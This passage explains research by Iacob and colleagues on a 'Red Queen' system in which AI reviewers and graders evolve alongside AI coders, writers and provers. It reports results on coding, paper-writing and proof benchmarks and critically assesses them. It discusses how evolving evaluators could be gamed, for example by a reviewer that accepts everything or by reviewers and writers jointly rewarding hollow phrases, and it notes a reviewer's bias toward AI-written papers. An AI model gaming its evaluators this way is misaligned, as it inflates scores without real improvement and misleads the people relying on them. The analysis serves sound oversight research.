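The main baseline, HGM-H, combines Hyperagents with the same way of choosing parents but keeps its evaluators fixed. Iacob and colleagues first compared the systems on coding, where tests can check the results. The Red Queen system adds an evolving code reviewer whose judgements supplement the tests.

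On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, the Red Queen coder solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%) and the baseline coder solved 21 (75.0%). With so few tasks and only one search for each system, a difference of two tasks could easily be luck. On the larger Polyglot test, the Red Queen coder solved 119 of 166 tasks (71.7%) and the baseline coder solved 116 (69.9%), though the Red Queen search used 26% to 42% fewer tokens.

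It is also doubtful that the reviewer's judgements produced the DeepSWE gain. The system had replaced its reviewer three times before the winning coder appeared, but every reviewer up to then had accepted most patches that failed the tests. Only the last reviewer, which took over later, was much stricter. It accepted 21% of failing patches, but also only 35% of passing ones.

Work on the reviewer may also have improved the coder directly, because 83% of the accepted edits that changed code affected parts the two shared.

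For paper writing, the writers worked from the titles and abstracts of existing papers. Iacob and colleagues then gave 100 papers from each writer to four AI reviewers.

| AI reviewer | Baseline writer's papers accepted | Red Queen writer's papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt from Sakana AI | 1% | 5% |
| Reviewer from the Hyperagents study | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the baseline run | 64% | 86% |
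| Reviewer from the Red Queen run | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The search that found this Red Queen writer used about five times as many tokens as the search that found the baseline's. Another Red Queen writer, found with about as many tokens as the baseline's, averaged 38.8%, so the extra search made little difference. The gain also remains if the reviewer from the Red Queen run is left out, since the averages would then be 25.7% and 43.7%.

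Still, no human expert read the papers. The four reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of the same Red Queen papers, so their judgements are weak evidence of quality. The result shows that the writer got better at satisfying several AI reviewers, including three that had not guided its evolution.

On Olympiad proofs, the Red Queen prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the baseline and 4.07 for a prover designed by people. Without the grader from its own run, its average fell to 4.03, roughly level with the human-designed prover's 4.08 and still above the baseline's 3.60. These averages cover only 20 problems.

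At the end of an epoch, the system can change the tasks instead of the evaluator. In the robotics task from the Hyperagents study, it put progressively larger obstacles in the walking robot's path, on a schedule set by the researchers. In the final jumping test, all five runs with the obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five ordinary runs.

### What stays fixed one level up

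In the Red Queen system, the evaluator is itself a candidate, judged by another evaluator. A run can replace its reviewer, but it cannot change the anchor, the replacement rule, the rule for choosing parents, or the *harness*, which is the code that runs the tests and records the scores. Beyer and Schwefel's nested evolution strategies also had a fixed top level.

The anchor is meant to stop the reviewers and writers from drifting away from the intended goal together. It requires a new reviewer to agree with human decisions about papers the writers did not produce. If the system instead chose whichever reviewer gave the writers the highest scores, a reviewer that accepted everything would win immediately. Less obviously, the reviewers might start scoring certain phrases highly and the writers might start using them, which would raise scores without improving the papers.

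That independence has a drawback, because a reviewer can judge human-written papers accurately and still misjudge AI-written ones. The baseline's reviewer had the highest accuracy on held-out human papers, at 88%, but it accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones.

To correct this kind of bias, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The reviewer's score became

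$$Q = \frac{p_+}{2} + \frac{p_-}{4} + \frac{r}{4}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are its accuracy on the anchor's accepted and rejected papers, and *r* is the share of the collected AI papers that it rejects. Suppose one reviewer is 84% accurate on both kinds of anchor paper and rejects 30% of the AI papers, while another is 80% accurate and rejects 70%. Their scores are 0.705 and 0.775, so the reviewer that is less accurate on the anchor takes over.

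Something similar happened in the experiment, where accuracy on held-out human papers fell from 84% to 80%, but the new reviewer accepted around 30% of both human and AI papers. It was stricter than people, who had accepted half of the human papers. The formula also assumes that all the collected AI papers deserve rejection, which nobody checked.

When the anchor is the only criterion, it can support only a finite amount of improvement. If the system scores every reviewer exactly on the same 100 papers, each replacement must get at least one more paper right than the last, so there can be at most 100 replacements. If the scores are estimates that may be off by 3 points, a new reviewer could be up to 6 points worse than the old one. A weak or biased anchor can still let the reviewers drift. Even a good anchor only trains them to reproduce the decisions it contains, so Iacob and colleagues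 conclude that any gains beyond the benchmark must come from additional objectives.
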